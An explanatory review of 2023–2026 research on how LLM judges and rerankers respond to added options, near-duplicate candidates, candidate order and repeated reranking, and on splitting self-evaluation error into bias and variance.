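In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested how adding options affects the probabilities returned by Jev. This commercial model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and gives a probability for each option. Companies may compare these probabilities across lists or act only when one exceeds a threshold. Both uses make sense only if an option's probability doesn't depend on the other options on the list.

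The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then made 299,463 calls. Most asked Jev to identify what a customer wanted, such as help with a particular banking problem. For each text, they tracked the odds of the correct label against the wrong label Jev considered most likely. They measured shifts in these odds only on the 647 texts where both labels had received at least 5% probability, since these were the contested cases.

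The reported shifts are in nats, the unit for differences in natural logarithms. A shift of s nats multiplies or divides the odds by eˢ. The table shows the effect when the correct label starts with a 70% chance against its rival.

| Typical shift | Odds multiplied or divided by | A 70% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 nats | 1.22 | 66% or 74% |
| 0.52 nats | 1.68 | 58% or 80% |
| 1.02 nats | 2.77 | 46% or 87% |

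Adding one option shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, after the researchers subtracted the variation between identical calls. A news topic added to a list of banking requests received at most 0.1% of the probability but still shifted the odds by at least 0.20 nats. An option similar to the wrong label took probability from that label and moved the odds towards the correct one by about 0.10 nats. An option similar to the correct label did no detectable harm.

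The shift grew as the list got longer. With unrelated options, it was 0.26 nats for a list of four, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. When the researchers used labels from the same dataset first and added unrelated ones only after those ran out, the shift was 0.80 nats at 255 options. Long lists of unrelated options tended to lower the odds of the correct label, and accuracy fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. Removing irrelevant options from a long list is therefore likely to improve the correct label's odds.

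These shifts changed Jev's first choice less often than their size might suggest. On the banking questions, adding one option other than a paraphrase changed the first choice in 5% to 6% of cases, compared with about 1% between identical calls. The rate rose to 14% to 16% when the decision was contested. Adding one option barely changed overall accuracy, so the changes corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. A system that only needs the top answer may not be affected much, but one that uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7 could accept an option in one list and reject it in another.

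Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost removed the dependence, leaving shifts below 0.02 nats. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than choosing from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% using separate questions and 84.9% using the list. As with the images, seeing the alternatives made the judge less stable but better at choosing. Rajput and colleagues suggest using the list to pick an answer and the separate questions to get scores that can be compared.

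Jev's answer to a question depended on the options listed for that question, but putting unrelated questions in the same call had almost no effect, even when there were 128 of them.

### Near-copies of a wrong answer

Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the leading wrong label. Under Luce's rule, the paraphrase would count as a full new competitor, and the correct label's average probability would fall from 65.6% to about 49%. Under elimination by aspects, it would stay at 65.6%, and the two versions of the wrong label would share the rest equally. The correct label kept 64.0%, but the paraphrase took only about a third of the remaining probability. Jev's result for the correct label was therefore close to what elimination by aspects predicts, though Jev didn't treat the two wordings as equivalent.

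Adding weak candidates affects other decision models much more. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) added five paraphrases of one wrong option to each question in sets of 100. Accuracy fell from 88% to 56% for Laya-421M, which reads all the options together, and from 96% to 57% for Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, which scores each option separately. In one question, a customer asked about the interest rate on a credit card. Adding five paraphrases of "find a cash machine" reduced the probability Laya gave the correct option from 91% to 17%.

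Qwen scores each option separately, so the correct option keeps its score when others are added, and exact copies of a lower-scoring option would still rank below it. Some paraphrases must therefore have scored higher than the correct answer, and sharing out probability can't explain the whole fall in Qwen's accuracy. Each new wording gives a wrong answer another chance to score higher by chance.

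Ahmmed and Tuhin reduce the score of options that resemble one another:

adjusted score = score − ln(c)

The method divides each option's weight by c, an estimate of how many near-copies the option has, including itself. Six identical options each get a sixth of their former weight, so together they count as one. On Qwen, this raised accuracy from 57% to 74% with five paraphrases and from 63% to 87% with three.

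The adjustment didn't help Laya. The paraphrases had already affected how the model represented the other options. In 32 of the 100 questions, the correct option had fallen behind before the adjustment, and the adjustment didn't correct any of them. Ahmmed and Tuhin then trained a small add-on that stopped the options from attending to one another, which raised accuracy from 56% to 74%. Leaving it on all the time reduced accuracy on ordinary lists from 88% to 78%, so they switched it on only when the list contained near-copies. On banking questions, this version raised accuracy by only three points.

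Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, also blocks attention between candidates, in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters that choose among actions. This consistently made the models less sensitive to candidate order while keeping decision quality competitive. Blocking attention may therefore work better when it is built into a model than when it is added to an existing judge, which could explain why it failed on the image judges.

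### Do these results apply to models that reason in text?

The image judges and decision models mostly answered without reasoning, and many were small. Frontier models can write out a comparison before choosing, which might make them less sensitive to weak candidates, but there is little evidence on this.

The effect also occurs when the candidates are text. When Qwen3-VL-8B ranked three written answers to a question about an image, the excess was 36.2 points, higher than for pictures. The effect also remains when the judge writes its choice as an ordinary reply, rather than having its probabilities read from inside the model. The larger Qwen judge had an excess of 20.7 points in that case, though its replies were short answers without extended reasoning.

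*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with reasoning turned off or unavailable. The models chose between two investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk. The researchers then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. If this multiplied or divided the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other by a factor f, the model scored 2/(1 + f). A score of 1 means the odds didn't change, and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third.

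Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.50 and GPT-4o at 0.30. Yet every model consistently preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and cycles among three investments were rare. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, so the choice changes only when two options are nearly equal. The scores also partly reflect how strong a model's preferences are. Gemma 4's odds responded about forty times as strongly to a difference in value as the smaller Llama's, so they could shift a lot without changing its choice.

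Older evidence from hiring decisions is mixed. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested for the attraction effect, where adding an applicant who is clearly worse than one rival, but not the other, makes the first rival more popular. For a mechanical engineering job, GPT-4 showed no such effect until the weak applicant was given the same degree as the rival it was meant to help. Applicants worse than both rivals had little influence. Jev showed the opposite of attraction, so a designer can't assume that a weak candidate will always help the stronger one it resembles.

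More reasoning may not solve the problem. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether wording that suggested buying for pleasure or for practical use changed how often models chose a premium product. Larger models weren't reliably less affected, and turning on reasoning increased the effect for two of the four Qwen 3 models. These experiments changed the wording around the options but not the list itself, so they are only indirect evidence about shortlists.

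Chang and colleagues tested their images on one recent frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Searching for images that would sway Claude requires its internal probabilities, which they didn't have, so they used the images that had most affected Qwen3-VL-8B. With up to three tries per set, these images changed Claude's usual pick in 15.8% of sets, compared with 12.5% for randomly chosen inferior images and 20.0% for near-copies. Repeating the original question unchanged produced a different pick in 18.3% of sets, so the test couldn't separate the effect of weak candidates from Claude's ordinary variation between answers.

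## Whether reranking the same list again improves it

A system that reranks its own output may move up a good paper that the first pass ranked too low. But a model's ranking usually depends on the order of the candidates in the prompt, so a mistake in the first pass can affect the second.

### How a sliding window moves papers up

Suppose a list has eight papers and the model can rank only four at a time. It ranks a window of four papers that starts at the bottom of the list and moves up two places after each call. In the table, each paper's number is its true rank, with 1 being the best. The search engine has put the best four papers at the bottom, and the model ranks every window perfectly.

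| Pass | Places in the window | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| First | 5 to 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| First | 3 to 6 | 5, 6, 1, 2, 7, 8, 3, 4 |
| First | 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 3, 4 |
| Second | 5 to 8 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| Second | 3 to 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Second | 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Only two papers carry over from each window to the next, so papers 3 and 4 stay at the bottom during the first pass, even though the model makes no mistakes. The second pass moves them up, and a third would change nothing. With the usual window of 20 and step of 10, one pass by a perfectly consistent judge guarantees the correct top ten, and each further pass guarantees the next ten.

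Real rerankers leave good items low in the list in the same way. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) compared the positions of relevant passages before and after one pass and described many of them as "trapped" near where they started. The hiring system in *ConFit v3* (2026) ranks its 20 résumés twice because a single pass often fails to bring strong applicants to the top.

### How position bias affects each pass

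The example assumed a judge that ignores the order of the papers. Suppose instead that paper A is better than paper B by 0.3 points on the model's internal scale, but the model adds 0.5 points to whichever paper comes first in the prompt. If the search engine lists B first, B scores 0.5 against 0.3 for A and stays first. The next pass starts from the same order and gives the same result, so the ranking has converged on the wrong paper, though it would have converged on A if A had been listed first.

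A model that favours the later paper may never settle on an order. If A comes first, B outscores it 0.5 to 0.3 and moves ahead. On the next pass A comes second and outscores B 0.8 to 0, so the two keep swapping places.

Both kinds of bias occur. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, moved the relevant passage through all 20 places in the prompt and found that existing rerankers did worse when it came late. They suggest this happens mainly because language models tend to give the start of a prompt more attention, and because the lists used for training mostly come from search engines, which put relevant passages near the top. When a model leaves passages out of its answer, many systems append them in their original order, which can add to the problem.

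In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of passages in both orders. Six leaned towards the second passage on average, GPT-4 only slightly. At its average log-odds, Llama-3-70B would pick the second passage 96% of the time, while Mixtral would almost always pick the first.

On the first pass, a reranker can reasonably give the starting order some weight, because a search engine's order is evidence of relevance. In *ResRank* (2026), reversing that order lowered a reranker's average score by more than six points out of 100, and random orders produced scores in between. On the second pass, the order mostly reflects the model's own earlier ranking, so a model that relies on it again is partly counting the same evidence twice.

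### Five passes over the same lists

Czinczoll and colleagues tested repeated reranking with RankZephyr, a model trained for ranking, and two general-purpose models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B. They used 1,000 Amazon product searches (80% of them of difficult types), 43 web searches from the standard 2019 benchmark TREC DL19, and 147 queries about events after April 2025 (FutureQueryEval). The table shows nDCG multiplied by 100, averaged over five runs.

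| Test and model | nDCG@5, one pass | nDCG@5, five passes | nDCG@40, one pass | nDCG@40, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, RankZephyr | 76.0 | 76.7 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Amazon, Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 79.9 | 90.6 | 89.3 |
| Amazon, Gemma3-4B | 76.6 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| DL19, RankZephyr | 67.7 | 67.0 | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| DL19, Qwen3-8B | 65.5 | 67.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| DL19, Gemma3-4B | 61.5 | 60.7 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
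| FutureQueryEval, RankZephyr | 62.4 | 62.9 | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| FutureQueryEval, Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| FutureQueryEval, Gemma3-4B | 54.3 | 56.7 | 59.9 | 61.8 |

Scores rose in 12 of the 18 comparisons. On DL19, nDCG@40 rose for every model, but nDCG@5 fell for two. This fits how the window works, since one pass can bring the best papers to the top, while lower positions need more passes. A perfectly consistent judge with the usual window would leave the top five unchanged after the first pass. The drops on Amazon therefore suggest that the models' preferences changed from pass to pass, mostly for the worse.

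Czinczoll and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that the method "consistently" improves performance, with strong gains in nDCG@40 on difficult types of Amazon query. Two of the three models got worse on Amazon by both measures. The third, RankZephyr, gained only 0.09 points in nDCG@40, and it lost 0.12 points when the prompt asked it to improve the existing ranking instead of ranking from scratch. The breakdown by type of query covers only nDCG@5, so it doesn't show the claimed nDCG@40 gains on difficult queries. In their conclusion, the researchers more accurately describe the Amazon results as mixed and highly dependent on the model.

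That breakdown does suggest that repetition may help with some types of search. On searches that compare products, such as a request for a cheaper alternative to a named brand, two of the models more than doubled their nDCG@5 by the tenth pass. The sample contained few of these searches, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Qwen improved on every type except searches with several requirements, such as headphones with a maximum price and a minimum battery life. Those searches presumably explain its overall decline.

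Most of the benefit came early. On DL19, the second pass produced 64% to 83% of the five-pass gain in nDCG@40, and the models had reached 82% to 93% of it by the third. But small changes in the average don't prove that the rankings have converged, because some lists may improve while others get worse. Gemma's nDCG@5 on FutureQueryEval fell from 57.0 after three passes to 55.5 after four, then rose to 56.7 after five.

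On Amazon, Qwen scored higher after one pass than RankZephyr did after five, so the choice of model mattered more than the number of passes.

Earlier experiments showed a similar pattern. In *RankVicuna*, Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2023) ran their reranker for up to ten passes. On DL19, nDCG@10 rose from 50.6 for a keyword search to 66.8 after one pass and 68.4 after two, then stayed roughly level. The same researchers tested the reranker's successor in *RankZephyr* (2023), where going from one pass to three added less than a point on five of six tests and lowered the score by 0.6 points on the sixth.

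### Rearranging the calls instead of repeating them

A single pass over 100 candidates already takes nine calls, made one after another. Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026), in *Deal With It*, got similar results from six calls in two rounds. They dealt the search results into five groups, so that the first group got the candidates in places 1, 6, 11 and so on. The model ranked the candidates within all five groups at the same time, then ranked the top four from each group in a final call.

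The grouping matters because only four papers can advance from each group. If a group holds t of the true top ten and sends on q papers, it loses max(t − q, 0) of them. Suppose the search engine ranks all of the true top ten in its first 20 results. If those 20 papers form one group, the system discards six of the top ten. Dealing the papers out across the groups puts four of those 20 in each, so the system discards none of the top ten.

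Clavié and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of the search engine, no other split with equal quotas loses fewer of the top ten on average. They also show that groups of neighbouring results lose more as the search engine improves, because the best papers are then closer together.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the reranker, dealing scored an average nDCG@10 of 57.6 over ten tests, compared with 57.9 for the sliding window and 54.9 for groups of neighbouring results. The difference between dealing and the sliding window was not statistically significant. With 1,000 candidates and a different model, the two methods produced rankings of about the same quality, but dealing took three rounds and about 10 seconds per query, while the sliding window took 99 rounds and 115 seconds.

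These experiments suggest that extra rounds often add little to the top ten, though they don't test five passes of the sliding window. Clavié and colleagues also cite an evaluation of a tournament method in which a second tournament doubled the tokens used and added only 0.6 points.

### Measuring whether a ranking survives a shuffle

A ranking can have a good nDCG score even if the model would have ranked the same candidates very differently when given them in another order. Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested this with film and book recommendations in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. They gave three small open models each set of candidates in 20 random orders. The models always returned the same ranking for the same input, so any variation came from the order in which the candidates were listed.

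Let q(i, j) be the share of the 20 rankings that put item i above item j. The researchers used three measures of consistency:

- Pairwise preference instability (PPI) divides the prompt into regions, such as its beginning, middle and end, and calculates q(i, j) for each combination of regions that the two items occupied. It takes the highest value minus the lowest, then averages over all pairs. If A beats B every time when A is near the beginning and B near the end, but only 40% of the time when they swap regions, the gap for that pair is at least 0.6.
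- Global preference inconsistency (GPI) looks for the one ranking that best fits all 20, then measures the average share of pairwise preferences that contradict it.
- Listwise output consistency (LOC) is the average Kendall's τ between the rankings, where τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite orders)/(all pairs). It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

PPI probably exaggerates instability when two items are close. Three regions give nine combinations, so 20 rankings provide only about two per combination. A model that ignored order would still score zero.

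Bito and colleagues compared a single ranking with three remedies. Bootstrapping combines the rankings from three shuffles of the list. STELLA estimates a model's position bias in advance and uses the estimate to correct the model's choices. Sequential greedy selection (SGS) picks the top item, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B with 25 films. The hit rate is the share of cases where the top five included at least one relevant film.

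| Method | Passes for 25 films | Hit rate | PPI (lower is better) | GPI (lower is better) | LOC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | 1 | 55.6% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Bootstrapping | 3 | 54.8% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| STELLA | Up to 10, plus calibration | 59.2% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SGS | 25 | 56.3% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

STELLA had the highest hit rate and the least consistent rankings for all three models on both datasets, while SGS was always the most consistent. A LOC of 0.64 means two rankings of the same films disagree on 18% of pairs. STELLA's rankings disagree on 44%, close to the 50% expected from random orders.

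STELLA did reduce the average effect of position. If position had no effect, films in each of the 25 positions would reach the top five 20% of the time, and STELLA came closer to this than a single ranking did. But ranking the films at random would also produce a 20% rate for every position, so equal rates don't show that preferences between the films are stable.

Rankings this close to random can't contain much information about the films, so STELLA's lead suggests that the untrained models were doing little better than chance, if at all. Good recommendations can also be consistent. In a related experiment in *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), training the same Llama model for the task improved both quality and consistency, raising its hit rate on films from 48% to 99% and its Kendall's τ from 0.54 to 0.89.

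Unlike repeated reranking, SGS discards the old order after every pick, so most films' final places depend on several shuffles instead of one. The first pick still depends on a single order, though, and SGS wasn't always the most stable method at the top of the list. When Mistral ranked films, bootstrapping had slightly better agreement in the top five than SGS.

Each of the 25 passes reads fewer films than the last, but together they process 325 film descriptions, compared with 25 in a single pass. For Llama, this raised nDCG@5 only from 0.230 to 0.232, so the extra compute mostly improved consistency. Removing the winners also changes the set of candidates the model compares, which can affect how it ranks them.

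### Why sorting depends on the starting order

Pairwise judging can also depend on the starting order if the system sorts the list instead of comparing every pair, because sorting assumes that the model's answers fit a single ranking. Zeng and colleagues tested this assumption by having models compare each pair from a set of 100 passages in both orders. They recorded a tie when the two answers conflicted, then counted the groups of three passages whose results were inconsistent.

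Between 2.6% and 6% of all groups of three were inconsistent, depending on the model. Strict cycles, which have no ties, made up under 0.1%. In most of the inconsistent groups, a model tied A with B and B with C but preferred C to A. Even a sensible judge could do this if it couldn't detect small differences, since two small differences can add up to a noticeable one.

Ties like these can still stop a good passage from rising. Bubble sort compares neighbours and swaps them if the lower one wins. Suppose the list starts as A, B, C, the judge prefers C to A, and B ties with both. Neither B nor C moves up, so the algorithm never compares C with A, and running the sort again wouldn't help. The list would also have stayed as it was if it had started as C, B, A.

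Zeng and colleagues reversed the search engine's order, which put most of the relevant passages near the bottom. With bubble sort, nDCG@10 fell from 65.4 to 41.5 for Llama-3-8B and from 72.0 to 67.7 for GPT-4. Heapsort, which arranges passages in a tree and can compare passages that start far apart, lost only 2.6 points with Llama and 0.5 with GPT-4. It also needed fewer comparisons than bubble sort, about 970 per list instead of 3,570. Other starting orders might be harder for heapsort, since the researchers chose this one to be difficult for bubble sort.

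Many of the ties come from position bias, so correcting the bias also helps with sorting. Zeng and colleagues averaged the log-odds from both orders of each pair, much as Swap-Pair does for images, and added an example to the prompt showing that the answer shouldn't depend on order. When sorting started from the search engine's order, these changes raised bubble sort's nDCG@10 from 65.4 to 71.5 for Llama-3-8B and from 72.0 to 74.8 for GPT-4. *BlitzRank* (2026) handles cycles by treating the passages involved as tied and placing them in the same tier.

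Zeng and colleagues also combined rankings from different models and sorting methods, with less consistent results. Combining six models with heapsort scored 75.0 on DL19, compared with 74.2 for the best single model. They write that combining rankings consistently reduced the effect of the starting order, but with bubble sort the combined rankings varied more than most individual models' rankings. On the reversed list, a combination of methods using Llama-3-8B scored 56.1, lower than four of the five methods reported alongside it. The fifth scored only 40.8, and a bad ranking can pull down the average.

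### Averaging over shuffles

In repeated reranking, the model receives the list in the order it produced last time. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced permutation self-consistency, which instead shuffles the list before every call and combines the resulting rankings. The combined ranking is the one that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs of items in total. For example, if three shuffles produce the rankings ABC, BAC and ACB, the combined ranking is ABC, which disagrees with each of the other two on one pair.

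Tang and colleagues prove that averaging the rankings from repeated shuffles converges on the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows, provided that each call gets at least some items in the right relative order and shuffling makes its other mistakes random. The second condition is reasonable for mistakes that depend only on position. But if a model ranks longer passages higher wherever they appear, shuffling doesn't remove that bias, and the average converges on a ranking that favours length.

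The method worked best when the models made many ordering mistakes and the items had a definite order. With 20 shuffles, GPT-4's average correlation with the correct order of ten arithmetic expressions rose from 0.84 to 0.90. On search results, scores improved for 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, but the gains varied widely. When GPT-4 ranked 100 keyword search results in windows, nDCG@10 on DL19 rose only from 75.0 to 75.7. When it ranked the top 20 results from a better search engine in one prompt, its score on the following year's test rose from 72.0 to 78.5.

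Five shuffles produced about two thirds of the gain from 20. Also making the model's output more random had little effect, so the useful variety came from changing the order. Unlike repeated passes, the shuffled calls can run at the same time. Czinczoll and colleagues didn't compare their five passes with an average over five shuffles, which would have shown whether feeding the order back has any advantage for the same number of calls.

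### Making the model less sensitive to order

Training can remove some of the bias. In 2023, Pradeep and colleagues included shuffled lists in RankVicuna's training. Shuffling the candidates from a strong search engine then lowered the model's nDCG@10 on DL19 only from 74.6 to 72.7, compared with a drop from 76.5 to 58.9 for a version trained without shuffled lists. The model trained with shuffled lists did slightly worse when candidates stayed in the search engine's order, probably because it relied less on that order, which was informative.

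Qiao and colleagues used a more careful version of this training, placing each passage in a variety of positions and giving less weight to moves that a biased reranker often makes, such as keeping the first passage first. Shuffling the input then lowered their reranker's average nDCG@10 over ten tests from 52.4 to 52.0, while the model they started from fell from 51.6 to 49.8. Their reranker did slightly worse than some others when the relevant passage was already in the first few places.

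They also compared training with averaging over shuffles. On DL19, all 20 single rankings from their newly trained model beat the older model's average over those shuffles, and 17 of 20 did on the following year's test. Averaging still improved the new model, but by less than it improved the older one.

*One Pass, Any Order*, by Bito and colleagues, goes further with InvariRank, a method that changes how the model reads the list. The model processes each candidate using only the user's history and that candidate's description, without seeing the other candidates. It also gives every candidate the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the user's history. A candidate's score therefore shouldn't depend on where it appears in the list.

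The table compares InvariRank with ordinary training on the same Llama model. Both methods need one pass for 25 items.

| Test and method | nDCG@10 | Kendall's τ across shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Films, ordinary training | 0.849 | 0.886 |
| Films, InvariRank | 0.817 | 0.988 |
| Books, ordinary training | 0.411 | 0.776 |
| Books, InvariRank | 0.387 | 0.983 |

Blocking attention between candidates accounted for most of the effect. On films, it gave a τ of 0.919 by itself, compared with 0.539 for shared position numbers alone.

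With InvariRank, the model can no longer compare candidates with one another while it scores them. Bito and colleagues acknowledge that this may discard useful information. It could be a serious limitation for the comparative product searches that seemed to gain most from repeated reranking. InvariRank also gains almost nothing from another pass, because ranking its own output again should return nearly the same list, including any mistakes unrelated to position.

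## Whether more comparisons remove a judge's errors

Averaging over shuffled orders reduces mistakes that depend on position, but not a preference for long passages. Similarly, extra votes remove errors that vary from call to call, but if a judge usually makes the same mistake, extra votes make that mistake more certain.

Suppose a judge compares a correct solution with an incorrect one and picks the incorrect one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent votes is then wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

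### Splitting the error into bias and variance

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error with a formula. Across all pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate in a pool, the ranking error is the share in which the incorrect candidate scores at least as high.

For a single pair, let Z be 1 if the judging procedure gets the order wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let p be the probability that it gets it wrong. The average of Z is then p. A perfect procedure would average 0, so the bias is p and the squared bias is p². The variance of Z is the average of Z² minus the square of the average of Z. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² is the same as Z and also averages p, which makes the variance p − p², or p(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives back the error:

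p = p² + p(1 − p)

The error of a whole ranking splits in the same way when averaged over all the pairs. The table applies the formula to majority votes on two pairs, one where a single vote is wrong 60% of the time and one where it is wrong 40% of the time.

| Votes | Error, 60% pair | Squared bias | Variance | Error, 40% pair | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
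| 5 | 0.683 | 0.466 | 0.217 | 0.317 | 0.101 | 0.217 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.716 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.024 | 0.130 |

The variance is the same for both pairs in every row, although the error rises for one and falls for the other. An engineer who reran the votes and found that the verdicts agreed more often couldn't tell whether the error was rising or falling. In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average error would stay at 50% while the variance fell from 0.24 to 0.13 and the squared bias rose from 0.26 to 0.37.

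"Bias" has an unusual meaning here. A judge that tosses a coin has no preference, yet half of its error counts as bias, because p = 0.5 gives 0.25 each for squared bias and variance. Ties also count as errors, so a judge that always gives full marks to both a correct and an incorrect solution counts as consistently wrong about them.

### Choosing one solution from 128

Buvanesh and colleagues had two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, write 128 solutions to each problem and then judge their own solutions. The problems were competition mathematics from HMMT, programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and puzzles from Reasoning Gym. The researchers compared three ways of judging. One rated each solution on its own several times. Another, from Singh and colleagues, compared pairs of solutions with similar records.

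The third was their own method, SCORPIO. It splits the candidates into random groups of four and asks the judge to rate all four in one call. It repeats this with new groups, then averages each candidate's ratings and picks the one with the highest average. For 128 candidates, each round takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for rating them one at a time.

On the mathematics problems and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the better rival's. It also matched that rival's best result at 17% to 41% lower total cost. On the programming tasks, all three methods reached about the same accuracy.

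But SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below its ceiling across the six combinations of model and benchmark. That ceiling is pass@128, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool.

The researchers then ran each method 20 times on the same candidates to estimate p for every pair. Between SCORPIO's tenth and twentieth rounds, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the error. The researchers fitted a + b/√M to the variance, where M is the number of rounds, and estimated that squared bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error with unlimited rounds.

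The definition of bias almost guarantees that last figure. As rounds accumulate, each candidate's average rating settles, and the order of any two candidates with different averages becomes fixed. The judge is then either always right or always wrong about each pair, so nearly all the remaining error counts as bias, whether it affects 1% of pairs or 40%. The amount of remaining error is more informative. After 20 rounds of Qwen judging its own solutions, 17% of pairs were still in the wrong order on the mathematics problems and 23% on the programming tasks.

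Squared bias did fall at first. Buvanesh and colleagues explain this with a pair in which the correct solution has the higher average rating but the two solutions' ratings overlap. A few ratings may put the incorrect solution ahead by chance, and averaging more ratings makes this less likely. If the incorrect solution has the higher average, more ratings make the wrong order more likely. Squared bias levels off once the judge orders most pairs of the first kind correctly and the remaining errors come from the second kind.

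Even a few persistent errors can make the final choice wrong, since the system returns only the top candidate. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts are wrong solutions that its judge always rates above any correct one. A pool of eight attempts contains at least one of them 15% of the time, and a pool of 128 does 92% of the time. A larger pool therefore raises pass@N but also makes such a solution more likely to win. This fits another of the researchers' results, in which the accuracy of Singh and colleagues' method fell further behind pass@N as the pool grew. The knockout guarantee rules out such solutions by assuming that the judge favours the correct candidate in every pair.

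A larger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had the same problem. It made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and then judged them using SCORPIO. Its accuracy levelled off about nine points below pass@8. The judge compared summaries of the attempts, so missing details may have caused some of its mistakes.

Better selection could still make a large difference for frontier models. On Terminal-Bench 4, giving GPT-6 Astra five attempts and counting any success raises the share of tasks it solves by 13.0 percentage points. For Claude Fable 5.1, the gain is 20.9 points.

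### What random grouping can fix

One competition problem shows how judging several solutions together can correct an error that repeated ratings don't. The task is to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations for positive numbers x, y and z. The correct answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 gets 576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 45 were correct and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would also have chosen the wrong answer.

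Buvanesh and colleagues tracked the model's ratings of one of the wrong solutions. The model rated it 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when the solution was presented alone, but 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 attempts when it was presented in random groups of four. In one of these groups, three solutions had the answer 576 and the fourth had 1/576. After comparing the answers, the model checked the assumption behind 576 and rated the three wrong solutions 1 and the correct one 10.

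Asking the model the same question 20 times had only reproduced its mistake, but showing it a rival answer gave it a reason to check a step it had otherwise accepted.

This benefit probably depends on which other solutions the judge sees. About 73% of random groups containing the solution in the example would include at least one of the 45 correct ones. If only two of the 128 solutions were correct, that share would fall below 5%. Seeing two different wrong answers might also prompt the judge to check them, but joint scoring could help least when correct solutions are rare.

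Larger groups don't solve this. Putting eight solutions in each group reduced variance faster for the same money, but it raised the squared bias on programming tasks, possibly because comparing so many at once is harder. Groups of four were a compromise between reducing variance and limiting bias.

Random grouping also doesn't always have the lowest bias. Buvanesh and colleagues found that pairing solutions with similar scores, as Singh and colleagues do, had a lower squared bias than SCORPIO on programming tasks. But it made the verdicts less consistent than random grouping did, even when the random groups were also pairs. With a much larger budget, the lower bias might outweigh the extra variance, but within the budgets they tested, SCORPIO's total error was similar or lower.

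The first few repetitions can be well worth the extra compute. In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B scored unfinished solutions at intervals, and the system dropped the lowest quarter each time. Scoring each unfinished solution three times instead of once raised the accuracy of the final answer by two to six points, though it still fell short of pass@N.

### Asking a different model

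If more votes from one judge can't correct its persistent errors, a different judge might. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-4B's solutions but had other models judge them in 20 rounds of SCORPIO. The table compares GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of those solutions with Qwen judging its own.

| Test | Ranking error, Qwen as judge | Ranking error, GPT-OSS as judge | Correct final answers, Qwen as judge | Correct final answers, GPT-OSS as judge |
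|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT mathematics | 0.17 | 0.07 | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| LiveCodeBench programming | 0.23 | 0.13 | 57.0% | 71.6% |

These are large gains, but GPT-OSS-20B is also a more capable model. A larger Qwen model improved the results too, so a judge doesn't have to come from a different family to help.

A comparison with Gemma-4-E4B better isolates the effect of differences between the judges, because its squared bias on the programming tasks was almost the same as Qwen's (0.17 and 0.18). The two judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with only Gemma right on 7.7% and only Qwen right on 6.2%. Since Qwen was wrong on 23% of pairs in total, both judges must have been wrong on about 15%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 5%.

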